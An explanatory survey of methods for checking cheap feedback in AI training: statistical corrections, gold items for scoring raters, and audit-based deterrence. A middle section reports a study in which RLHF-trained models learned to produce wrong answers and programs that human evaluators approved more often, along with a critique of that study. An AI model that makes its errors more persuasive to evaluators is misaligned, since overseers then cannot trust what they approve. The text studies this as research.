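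Prediction-powered inference has so far been most useful where cheap judgments are plentiful and reasonably good. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses it to correct an AI judge's ratings of ranked results, and tests it on a public benchmark and a live product experiment. People label single documents, but the score applies to a whole query, so the paper adapts the method to account for the difference.

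*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only if the predictions are independent of the audited data. A developer who retrains a reward model on 400 verdicts can't then use the same 400 to measure its errors, because the model will look more accurate on them than elsewhere. The usual confidence interval is also unreliable when there are few audits. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests a bootstrap instead, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

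An older approach, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates two rates from the audits: $q_1$, the share of good outputs that the cheap feedback approves, and $q_0$, the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If it approves a share $a$ of all outputs, then

$$\hat\theta=\frac{a+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the worked case, $q_1$ is 260/270 and $q_0$ is 70/130, which again gives 67.5%. But the standard error is 3.3 points, larger than if the cheap ratings were ignored. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this older correction always has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference. However, it still works if the audited set has a different proportion of good outputs from the rest, as long as $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same in both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) claims this kind of robustness for its own bias-corrected estimate, under an assumption about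 the judge.

Measuring the two rates once, before training, is not enough because training can change them. If the policy learns to write more convincing errors, $q_0$ falls.

### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether people became worse at spotting a model's errors after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They compared hurried human judgments with a more reliable standard, using outputs from before and after training.

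In the question-answering task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset, for which three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The team trained the model in separate runs against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, which used problems from the APPS dataset, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, but it counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

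The human evaluators were 35 people hired through a freelancing site, who judged answers, and 10 students with Python experience, who judged programs. They judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset and had three minutes per answer or ten per program. They earned more for correct judgments, didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and saw each question only once.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
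|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it missed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, which means that a few gullible people did not produce the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049.

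After training, the wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often. The researchers warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be fooled in the same way.

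Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that in the question-answering runs, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could not check the answer. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages did not contain enough to determine the answer. Without that information, a policy can do little more than guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

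They then reran the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had ended at about 50% in the original setup. (In the appendix, they report a rise from 36% to 70%.) When they removed the passage but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

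They attribute the original rise in reward and fall in accuracy entirely to the missing text, but in that last run, with the new model and prompts, accuracy no longer fell even without the text. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn the right answers, but some of the original decline must have depended on the older model or the original prompts.

The researchers did not rerun the other question-answering setting, the programming experiment or the human evaluations. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and program length was tightly limited, but the researchers say they would be somewhat surprised if these two factors explained most of the effect.

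In a reply published with the critique, the original authors call their setup a "model organism", a deliberately built example of a failure. They say that the rewards were flawed by design, that they never rewarded or prompted deception of people, and that withholding the passage imitated raters with no time to read it. They add that common training software often shortens inputs. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that the line is debatable.

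This defense is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. A hurried rater may well skip a long passage, but a developer who wants correct answers has little reason to hide most of it from the policy. The paper also presented its pipeline as standard and, according to Chandna and colleagues, didn't mention the missing text. The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. But the human measurements are still valid, since the evaluators did have the passage, and they show that training against a reward that can't check answers can make errors harder for people to catch. The critics accept that this can happen but dispute how often and how strongly it does in a well-built pipeline.

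Old audits are unsafe to reuse if such a change is even possible. In the worked case, the cheap feedback approved 60 of 130 bad outputs, or 46%. Suppose training raises this to 70% and changes nothing else. The approval rate rises from 80% to 87.8%, although the share of good outputs is still 67.5%. Subtracting the old correction of 12.5 points gives 75.3%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates gives 83%, so both falsely indicate an improvement. In 400 new audits, the experts would overturn about 91 approvals instead of 60, and the estimate would return to 67.5%.

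## Building gold items and scoring raters with them

Estimates like these describe the cheap feedback as a whole but reveal little about any one rater. When people supply the ratings, some raters are much more accurate than others. A developer who can identify the less accurate raters can retrain them, give their ratings less weight or stop using them. The usual way to identify them is with gold items. The developer collects candidate items, establishes the right answer to each, hides them among the live items in raters' queues, scores the raters on them, and replaces them before too many people have seen them.

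*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) lists five properties of a good gold set, following a 2011 paper by Oleson and colleagues. The set should be small, since experts usually have to supply the answers and the developer pays raters for answers it already has. No rater should meet the same item repeatedly. Each item needs an objective, unambiguous answer, and the possible answers should come up about equally often. Gold items should also resemble the live ones in content and structure, or raters will learn to spot them. Checco and colleagues note that keeping the set small conflicts with the other requirements, because a set that meets them has to be fairly large and made for the particular job.

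### Finding candidates and settling their answers

Expert audits are a good source of candidate gold items. An audited output comes from a recent version of the policy, answers a real prompt and already has an expert verdict, so it needs little more than a second expert's agreement. Experts can also write items from scratch, but this costs more, and the mistakes they invent may not be the ones the policy makes. Old items on which nearly all raters agreed are cheaper than either, but they are mostly easy, and scoring raters on them rewards agreement with the majority even where the majority was wrong.

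The balance between good and bad items in the gold set matters because some raters approve everything. If 85% of live outputs are good and a 20-item gold set has the same mix, a rater who approves every item without reading it scores 17 out of 20. The same rater scores 10 if the set has ten good items and ten bad ones.

When a gold set has equal numbers of good and bad items, a rater's total score no longer estimates their accuracy on live outputs, most of which are good. A rater who approves 95% of good outputs and rejects 60% of bad ones may be right about 90% of the time on live outputs, but only 78% of the time on the gold set. Scoring the good and bad items separately solves this and shows how often the rater approves bad outputs.

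Oleson and colleagues proposed *programmatic gold* to reduce the cost of gold items. A program starts from items with known answers and introduces errors of a chosen kind. For instance, it could reverse one inequality in a proof that experts have checked, which gives a wrong proof with a flaw in a known place. One checked proof can yield many gold items this way. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) report in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that Oleson and colleagues' results indicate the method allows more gold per live item without raising costs.

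Programmatic gold needs checking too, because some changes leave the item correct. It also tests only the errors that someone thought to program. A reversed inequality, for example, is a reasonable test of whether a rater reads each line, but a poor test of whether the rater can resist a wrong argument that training has made persuasive.

Gold items are harder to match to live items in difficulty than in appearance. Hettiachchi and colleagues had workers draw boxes around every face in a photograph, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces rose from 1 to 14. A gold set made of photographs with two or three faces would have overstated the workers' accuracy. One way to check for a mismatch in difficulty is to compare how often raters disagree on gold and live items. If they disagree on 5% of the gold items and 20% of the live ones, the gold items are probably too easy.

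### Gold items for preference data

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better, and many of these comparisons have no clearly correct choice. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two long answers about the history of the bed, where either choice is defensible. If careful people split evenly on an item, a careful rater matches the stored answer half the time, the same as someone choosing at random.

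A gold item is a weak test of a rater when only a moderate majority of careful people would choose the stored answer. Suppose the developer wants at most about a 5% chance of mistaking a careful rater for a coin tosser, or the reverse. That takes about 60 items if 70% of careful people would choose the stored answer to each, but only eight if 98% would.

Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore use a reward model to find comparisons with clear answers. If the reward model gives the two answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, its estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

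$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_2-r_1}},$$

and its certainty is $2\,|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1. Scores that differ by 0.2 give a certainty of 0.10, and scores that differ by 5 give 0.99. The method ranks all the comparisons by certainty and takes the top ones as gold, and the researchers suggest that human experts then filter the list. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of its most certain tenth.

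In a test of this idea, 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, each made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two responses. Two of the nine were gold items. Half of the participants got real gold items chosen by certainty. The other half got the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

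| Type of gold | Accuracy on other items, both gold items right | Accuracy on other items, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The result fits the idea that an instruction tests only whether someone is reading, while a real item also tests judgment. But the evidence is weak. With 45 people in each half and seven scored items per person, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so a difference of 4 could easily be chance. The scored items were also not typical, because Liu, Cai and colleagues kept only comparisons where a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%. Otherwise they couldn't have known whether the raters were right.

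Gold items chosen by a reward model's certainty can reveal inattentive raters, but audited hard cases are also needed to reveal poor judgment. Gold items are meant to have certain answers and to follow the same distribution as the live items. These aims conflict for preference data because the clearest comparisons are among the easiest. The reward model also already gets most of them right, whereas human ratings are most useful where it is wrong.

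The same paper has a simple model for interpreting gold scores, in which a rater gives full attention to a share $\theta$ of the items and guesses at random on the rest. On items with two choices and an unambiguous correct answer, accuracy is then $(1+\theta)/2$. A score of 90% corresponds to attention on 80% of the items, and a score of 70% to attention on only 40%. Raters also make honest mistakes, so the model overstates inattention, but it shows why 70% is a bad score when there are only two choices.

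### How many gold items to use

Every gold item takes the place of a live one, so testing a rater more means getting fewer useful ratings. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best compromise for people who estimate quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each answer is the true value plus the worker's own constant bias plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The developer averages a worker's errors on $k$ gold items to estimate the bias, subtracts it from that worker's live answers, and averages the $r$ corrected answers to each live item. The expected squared error is

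$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac1k\right).$$

The $1/k$ term is the error added by knowing each bias only roughly. If each worker answers $\ell$ items in total, then $\ell-k$ of them are live, and $r$ is proportional to $\ell-k$. The best $k$ minimizes $(1+1/k)/(\ell-k)$, which gives $k=\sqrt{\ell+1}-1$, or about $\sqrt{\ell}$.

For a worker who answers 100 items, the best number of gold items is 9. Using only one would make the error 65% larger, and using 30 would make it 21% larger, so far too few is worse than too many. At 400 items the best number is 19, so the share of gold falls from 9% to about 5% as the job grows. If workers differ in noise as well as bias, the rule becomes roughly $\sqrt{3\ell}$. The more exact formula gives 15 for 100 items.

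A developer can also estimate workers' biases by comparing their live answers with other workers'. In theory this needs far fewer gold items, about $\ell/\sqrt{N}$ when each worker answers $\ell$ of $N$ live items. If each worker answers 100 of 10,000, that is one gold item. But the estimate depends on having the right model of the workers. When the researchers simulated workers with biases and analyzed the data as if there were none, this method needed almost half of each worker's items to be gold, and it still did worse than scoring workers on gold alone.

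They also tried the square-root rule on two real datasets. In one, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 American football games, and the best number of gold items was close to what the rule gives. In the other, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household products, and the best number was higher than the rule gives, though following the rule reduced accuracy only slightly. The students all tended to guess too low. Products with known prices exposed this shared mistake, which comparing the students' guesses with each other could not have done.

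The rule shows how to get the most accurate combined answers from a fixed number of ratings. A developer deciding whether one rater is good enough to keep instead needs to know how often a test of a given length gives the wrong result.

### Placing the items and scoring the raters

Checco and colleagues describe the default settings of CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform that later became Figure Eight. A worker began with a page of ten gold items. Each later page of ten items included one hidden gold item. Workers counted as trusted if they had judged at least four gold items and got at least 70% of them right. If the items had two possible answers, a worker guessing at random would get seven or more of the first ten right 17% of the time.

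Annotation for language models may be less systematic. Liu, Cai and colleagues write that the current system relies on an honor code or cumbersome expert checks, although this is a passing remark, not a survey of suppliers.

A stricter rule might ask for 16 right out of 20. If the rater is right on a share $a$ of gold items, and the answers are independent, the chance of passing is

$$\sum_{j=16}^{20}\binom{20}{j}a^{j}(1-a)^{20-j}.$$

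On a test of 20 gold items with an 80% pass mark, a rater with 90% accuracy fails about 4% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy passes about 24% of the time. If one item in ten is gold, a rater has to complete 200 items before the developer gets even this imprecise result. The table shows the error rates for shorter and longer tests with the same pass mark.

| Gold items and pass mark | Items completed, at one gold in ten | 90% rater fails | 70% rater passes | Wrongly failed among 500 good raters |
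|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, pass at 8 | 100 | 7.0% | 38% | 35 |
| 20, pass at 16 | 200 | 4.3% | 24% | 22 |
| 40, pass at 32 | 400 | 1.5% | 11% | 8 |
| 80, pass at 64 | 800 | 0.2% | 3% | 1 |

Suppose a team has 500 raters who are 90% accurate and 50 who are 70% accurate. On the 20-item test, 22 of the good raters and 38 of the weak ones fail, so more than a third of those who fail are good raters. The other 12 weak raters pass.

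Repeating the test increases the chance that a good rater will eventually fail. If the developer applies it to every block of 20 gold items and dismisses anyone who fails once, a rater with 90% accuracy has a 36% chance of dismissal within ten blocks. Giving people who fail a second set of 20, and dismissing them only if they fail both, reduces the false failures in each round to about 1 in 500, but a rater with 70% accuracy then passes a round 42% of the time.

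The gold answers must also be correct. If two of the 20 are wrong, the chance that a rater with 90% accuracy fails rises from 4% to 23%, because the rater usually answers those two items correctly and is marked wrong.

Dismissing a rater is often unnecessary. A score of 16 out of 20 is only a rough estimate, consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 94%. A developer can instead keep everyone and weight their votes. If raters make independent mistakes and right and wrong outputs are equally common, the best weight for a rater with accuracy $a$ is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. This is 2.20 at 90% and 0.85 at 70%, so one rater at 90% outvotes two opposing raters at 70%, but not three. The weights depend on the same few gold items as the pass mark, so a developer should pull extreme scores toward the average before calculating the weights.

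The positions of gold items should be partly random, because raters can easily notice an item that always comes tenth. But if each position has a 10% chance of being gold, some raters will see only a dozen gold items in 200 and others nearly 30. Choosing one random position in every block of ten gives each rater exactly 20.

### Showing raters the answers

Hidden gold items help a developer select good raters, but raters learn nothing from them. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) treats selecting workers and training them as separate strategies. *Visible gold* combines the two. The item looks like any other until the rater submits an answer, and then the rater sees the correct answer and a score.

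Hettiachchi and colleagues tested the effect of visible gold in a face-detection experiment with 140 photographs and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had already qualified for this kind of task. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered, and they counted a missed face as zero. Workers without visible gold averaged 73.7 out of 100.

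Of the five methods tested, only visible gold raised the average, to 75.5. Splitting photographs into smaller jobs, letting workers build on each other's boxes, and matching pay to the number of faces did not help, and some of these did much worse.

They then varied when the gold photographs appeared. Quality averaged 75.5 whether workers saw all the gold at the start or one gold photograph for every four ordinary ones. But with gold only at the start, quality declined as workers went on, much as it did with no gold at all, while regular gold kept it steady. A mixed schedule put gold at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then dropped to one for every 19 ordinary photographs after 50 tasks. It also kept quality steady, averaging 75.7, and used 11 gold photographs over 100 tasks instead of the regular schedule's 20.

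The best version reached 79.3. It used the mixed schedule, but workers who did badly on a gold photograph immediately got another, and those who failed three in a row were blocked if their average was low enough. A banner showed each person's running accuracy and quality tier, which affected bonuses. These features were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which produced the gain. Some of the gain may also come from which workers stayed. Many in the visible-gold versions left after a few photographs, which Hettiachchi and colleagues take as a sign that the checks put some of them off. This selection may be as useful as training to a developer who only needs good labels, but it makes the gain a weaker measure of how much workers learned.

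With visible gold, raters see the stored answer and can object when it is wrong, which they can't do with hidden gold. But they also learn which items were gold and can tell others.

### Raters who recognize gold or use a language model

Checco and colleagues showed that raters who cooperate can often identify gold items when the pool is small. These raters could then answer the gold items carefully and rush through the rest, which would keep their gold scores high while their live ratings got worse.

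A developer can limit this by tracking how many people have seen each item. If 500 raters each see 20 gold items, that makes 10,000 viewings. With a pool of 100 items, an average of 100 people see each one. To keep that number at 25, the developer needs 400 items. Programmatic gold helps fill a pool this size, although Checco and colleagues found that it didn't fully prevent recognition. A rater who scores much higher on old gold items than on ones nobody has seen before may be recognizing the old ones. Spot checks of live ratings also help, since a rater can't prepare for them by learning which items are gold.

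Raters can also submit a language model's answers as their own. Gold items don't reveal this if the model answers them correctly, as it often will on clear cases. A rater who copies answers that are right on 95% of gold items passes the 20-item test 99.7% of the time, even if the model is right on only 70% of the live items. The rater's score then measures the model's accuracy on items that are easier than the live ones.

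Copying answers from a language model harms the ratings even when each one looks acceptable. Two people who each make independent mistakes on 10% of items will both be wrong on 1%. If they both copy from the same model, and it is wrong on 10% of items, they will both be wrong on that 10%, and a third person who copies from it adds no information. Copied ratings could be even worse if the language model resembles the policy or the reward model, because it may then approve the same errors that they do.

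Shared mistakes can reveal raters who copy answers from the same language model. If two raters each get 10% of items wrong, then on 100 gold items that both have seen, they would share about one mistake if they worked independently and about ten if they copied. Hard items also make people err together, so the comparison needs a baseline from raters who worked under supervision. Developers can also run candidate gold items through widely used language models and keep some that the models get wrong, because a rater who simply copies will fail those. A ban on language models is difficult to enforce, so a developer may do better to give raters an approved tool and score the rater and the tool together, as long as the gold items include errors that the tool misses.

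### Keeping up with the current policy

A perfect score on gold items shows only that a rater can judge the kinds of output in the gold set. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, gold items made from the model's answers before training would have shown no change in the evaluators, even though they approved about 240 more of every 1,000 wrong answers after training. That training setup may have been unusual, but gold items would fail in the same way wherever the model's errors become more convincing.

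Adding items from expert audits of recent outputs keeps the gold set current. Suppose experts audit 400 randomly chosen approved outputs and find errors in 60, and a second review confirms the errors in 50 of those. Adding 50 outputs confirmed as good makes a balanced set of 100 new gold items. The good outputs are necessary because raters who see a new style only in outputs with errors will learn to reject the style.

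The pass mark has to change with the items. At least one rater has already missed each of the 50 errors, so they are harder to catch than a random sample of wrong outputs. If a good rater approves 95% of good outputs but catches only 60% of these errors, the rater's expected score on 20 balanced items is 15.5, and they would fall short of a pass mark of 16 about half the time. It would be fairer to give the new items to a group of trusted raters first and base the pass mark on their scores.

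Scoring old and new gold items separately helps explain a drop in accuracy. If raters still do well on the old items but badly on the new ones, they are probably still paying attention, but the outputs have become harder to judge. They may need more time, better tools or visible gold items that explain the new kind of error. If both scores fall, the raters are more likely to be careless or tired, or the latest recruits may be weaker.

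Gold items lag behind the policy even when they are refreshed. An error has to occur, turn up in an audit and pass a second expert's review before it can be used to test raters, and by then training has updated the policy many more times.

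## Deterring careless raters with rare audits

Gold items and audits identify careless raters only after those raters have submitted many ratings. If pay depends on the results, the prospect of a check may also make raters careful from the start. Economists usually analyze this effect with a model that Becker built in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) to work out how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how heavily to punish them.

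### When skimming stops paying

Becker assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. Offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. If the gain is $g$, the penalty is $F$ and the chance of punishment is $p$, the expected utility of the offense is

$$pU(g-F)+(1-p)U(g),$$

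where $U$ measures how much the person values each outcome. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average amount of money, gains nothing by offending when

$$pF\ge g.$$

Suppose a rater saves time worth 50 cents by approving an answer without reading it, and an audit always exposes this. At an audit rate of 2%, the audit penalty has to be at least 25 dollars to deter this. If the developer can withhold only 5 dollars, the audit rate has to be at least 10%, or five times as many audits.

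Rare audits look attractive in Becker's model because catching offenders uses up resources, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. For risk-neutral offenders, Becker concludes that society loses least when the chance of punishment is close to zero and the fine is correspondingly large. He adds that the theory doesn't assume perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. But people do have to respond to small probabilities, since a rater who treats a 2% risk as no risk will ignore any penalty.

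The simple formula also assumes a perfect audit. A real audit compares a rating with an expert verdict, so it shows whether the rating was right, not whether the rater read the answer. Let $d$ be the chance that a skimmed rating fails an audit, which is below 1 because audits miss some carelessness, and let $a$ be the chance that a careful rating fails, which is a false alarm. A skimmer expects to lose $pFd$ per rating and a careful rater $pFa$. Reading therefore pays when

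$$pF(d-a)\ge g.$$

Gao, Chen and Liu (2013), in *On Cost-Effective Incentive Mechanisms in Microtask Crowdsourcing*, derive a version of this for workers who choose how much effort to put in. If the audit gives the wrong result with probability $\epsilon$ in either direction, $d-a$ becomes $1-2\epsilon$. Stigler (1974, first published 1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, similarly argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then gives less protection from punishment.

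Luck matters more than expert mistakes when most outputs are good. If 15% of live outputs are bad, a rater who approves everything fails only 15% of audits. A careful rater who approves 95% of good outputs and rejects 80% of bad ones still fails about 7%. The table applies the formula to this case and some easier ones. The last two rows assume the experts make no mistakes.

| Situation | Skimmed ratings that fail | Careful ratings that fail | Penalty needed at a 2% audit rate (dollars) | Audit rate needed with a 5-dollar penalty |
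|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect audit | 100% | 0% | 25 | 10% |
| Audit wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 10% | 31 | 12.5% |
| Rater approves everything, 15% of outputs bad | 15% | 7.25% | 323 | Impossible |
| Rater approves everything, half of the checked items bad | 50% | 12.5% | 67 | 27% |

With a 5-dollar penalty, even auditing every live rating would not deter a rater who approves everything. A balanced gold set works better, but gold items would have to make up more than a quarter of the queue.

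The condition also fails when careful reading stops helping. In one setting of Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators of the trained model's answers would have earned more by tossing a coin. Larger penalties can't fix this, because $d-a$ is then zero or negative.

### Why the largest penalty is not always best

In Becker's model, the best fine for a risk-neutral person is everything the person owns, as Polinsky and Shavell (1984) note in *Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*. A developer can usually withhold only money it has not yet paid. It can put more at stake by raising the pay for each rating, but unlike a larger fine, which only people who get caught would pay, this means paying every careful rater more.

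Suppose an audit costs 10 dollars and always gives the right result. If the developer audits 5% of ratings, it must pay raters 10 dollars per rating to make skimming unprofitable, so each rating costs 10.50 dollars on average, including audits. If it audits every rating, it needs to pay raters only 50 cents, but the total is again 10.50 dollars. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the cheapest combination is to audit about 22% of ratings and pay about 2.24 dollars per rating, for a total of about 4.47 dollars. Very rare audits are therefore an expensive choice if the developer has to fund the penalty out of wages.

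A rater also has future work to lose. If staying on the job is worth 250 dollars more to a rater than leaving it, dismissal is a much larger penalty than losing any single payment. But careful raters fail audits too. With the rates from the table's third row and a 2% audit rate, dismissing people after one failed audit would, within 1,000 ratings, remove 95% of the raters who approve everything and 77% of the careful ones. The job would then be worth less to careful raters as well, which weakens the threat of losing it. A developer who uses dismissal has to base it on several checks.

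Stigler suggests that mild treatment of first offenders can make sense because a first offense may be almost accidental, and a longer record gives a better estimate of how likely the person is to offend again. Repetition also makes detection likely even when audits are rare. If a rater skims 100 answers at a 2% audit rate, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is audited.

Large, rare penalties also expose people to more risk than small, frequent ones. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, found that the largest possible fine may not be best when people dislike risk. If a perfect audit checks 2% of ratings and the penalty is 25 dollars, a rater who skims 100 answers loses 50 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 35 dollars. A 10% audit rate and a 5-dollar penalty give the same average loss, but the standard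 deviation is 15 dollars.

The extra risk increases deterrence. In Becker's model, a risk-averse person responds more to a larger penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of punishment. But when audits can wrongly flag careful raters, those raters bear some of the risk too, and they may demand higher pay or leave. The case for moderate penalties is therefore stronger when experts make more mistakes or when the questions are harder for careful raters.

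Larger offenses also need larger penalties. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. For raters, suppose that skipping one paragraph saves 20 cents, skipping the whole answer saves 50 cents, and an audit always reveals which the rater did. At a 10% audit rate, a flat $5 penalty costs a rater who skips either one 50 cents on average. Skipping a paragraph then loses the rater 30 cents on average, while skipping the whole answer breaks even, so a rater who intends to skip something does better to skip the whole answer. Penalties of $2 for a skipped paragraph and $5 for a skipped answer make both break even, so slightly larger penalties deter both without encouraging the worse offense.

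Successful deterrence can also tempt the developer to stop auditing. If every rater reads carefully, audits catch nobody, and the developer saves money by dropping them. Once raters notice, they have a reason to skim again. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

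For example, suppose an audit costs 10 dollars and catching a skimmed rating is worth 40 dollars to the developer, while the rater still saves 50 cents by skimming and risks losing 5 dollars if audited. In equilibrium, the developer audits 10% of ratings, so the rater does equally well on average by skimming or rating carefully. The rater skims 25% of ratings, which makes the expected benefit of an audit equal to its cost. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate but does not reduce skimming, because the skimming rate depends on the developer's costs and benefits.

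The developer can avoid this outcome by committing to an audit rate before raters decide how carefully to work. An announced rate just above 10% makes skimming unprofitable and costs about a dollar per rating, compared with the average loss of 10 dollars per rating in the equilibrium without commitment. The developer can make the commitment credible by writing the rate into a contract, letting someone else draw the sample, and publishing the number of audits. It is also less tempted to stop auditing if it uses the audits to estimate error rates, which it needs to supervise training even when the audits catch nobody.

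### Paying peer graders by spot check

Researchers have worked out some of these rules for university courses in which students grade one another's assignments. A teaching assistant (TA) grades a random share of the assignments, and those grades serve as expert verdicts. Under a simple rule that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proposed in 2016, a student receives the full reward unless the TA checks their grading and disagrees with it, in which case they lose part of the reward. If checks are frequent enough, careful grading is a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice whatever other students do.

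That rule checks everyone at the same rate. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) showed that a TA can do less work if the probability of a spot check depends on the grade a student reports. In the paper's model, an assignment is either good or bad. A student can spend effort $c$ to look at it and form an opinion, which may be wrong. The student earns a reward $R$ only if the TA spot-checks the assignment and agrees with the reported grade.

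In one of their examples, 80% of assignments are good, students and TAs each judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost of looking. If looking costs 50 cents, the reward is 12.50 dollars. A student who looks agrees with the TA 82% of the time. One who always reports "good" agrees 74% of the time. Careful work therefore adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of earning the reward, and the audit rate has to be

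$$p\ge\frac{c/R}{0.82-0.74}=\frac{0.04}{0.08}=50\%.$$

This is the earlier condition with $d-a=0.08$.

Under the report-dependent rule, a student who reports "good" needs only a 10% chance of being checked, and one who reports "bad" needs a 29% chance. At these rates, always reporting "good", always reporting "bad" and grading carefully all earn the student about 94 cents per assignment after subtracting the cost of effort. Raising both rates even slightly, by the same proportion, makes careful grading the best of the three.

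With three students per assignment, the TA has to grade 18% of assignments instead of 50%. That share rises as more students grade each assignment, reaching 23% with ten, because a larger group is more likely to include a "bad" report. The report-dependent rule can also work with smaller rewards. In this example, it requires a reward worth about 7.2 times the effort of looking, while the uniform rule requires at least 12.5 times, even if the TA checks every report.

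A check is a student's only chance to earn money, and a student who says "bad" without looking will usually disagree with the TA. Checking "bad" reports, the less common kind, more often makes up for that, so honest ones become worthwhile.

If students instead receive the reward automatically and lose it after a failed check, the rates reverse by the same reasoning. The TA checks 29% of "good" reports and 10% of "bad" ones, and has to grade about 26% of assignments. This arrangement is more natural for raters who are paid for every item, and approvals get audited more often.

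Even when the TA has already graded an assignment, the best report-dependent rule sometimes doesn't use that grade to check every student who graded it. Under the pay-when-checked rule, checking them all would give students who lazily report "good" more chances to collect the reward. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the TA would then have to grade more assignments overall to keep careful grading worthwhile. Students also have to know that some available TA grades won't be used to check them.

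These savings depend on the teacher knowing how common good assignments are and how accurate graders are. An extension lets students and TAs differ in accuracy, but the teacher still has to know how accurate each group is. The rule also covers only two possible grades, so applying it to detailed ratings would require further work.

Comparing students with each other is a cheaper way to check them. But if everyone reports "good", they all agree without reading anything. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown showed that several payment rules of this kind need strictly more spot checks than their simple rule. Suppose the course adds a one-dollar bonus for matching the other students when there is no spot check, and the others all report "good" automatically. A careful student will report "bad" for 26% of assignments and lose the bonus each time. Spot checks then have to outweigh an average of up to 26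 cents in lost bonus per assignment, as well as the 50-cent cost of looking.

This argument concerns the worst case, where other students have already stopped trying. Some peer-comparison payment rules reward honest agreement more than lazy agreement. Zarkoob and colleagues cite work in which even a small share of reliably honest graders leaves honesty as the only equilibrium. These rules can save expert time if most people already work carefully, but they are risky when everyone can give the same easy answer, such as approving a plausible response.

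The open-source peer-grading system *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) leaves peer-comparison rewards off by default for this reason. Instructors choose how many assignments to spot-check, and by default the system selects them uniformly at random. During a check, the TA grades the assignment and then scores each student's review of it out of 10.

New students start in a supervised pool, where a TA also grades every assignment and only the TA's grade counts. They become independent after earning at least 35 of 50 points on their five most recent reviews, some of which can be practice reviews of assignments with known grades. A poor result on a later spot check can return them to the supervised pool.

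In one course with 117 students, about 40% were independent by the first assignment and 80% by the second. The share stayed near 80% as some students lost and regained that status. Zarkoob and colleagues take this as a sign that the system motivated students, but the course had no comparison group, so the effect of spot checks is unclear. Expert review was also frequent, with 460 TA reviews for 1,203 submissions.

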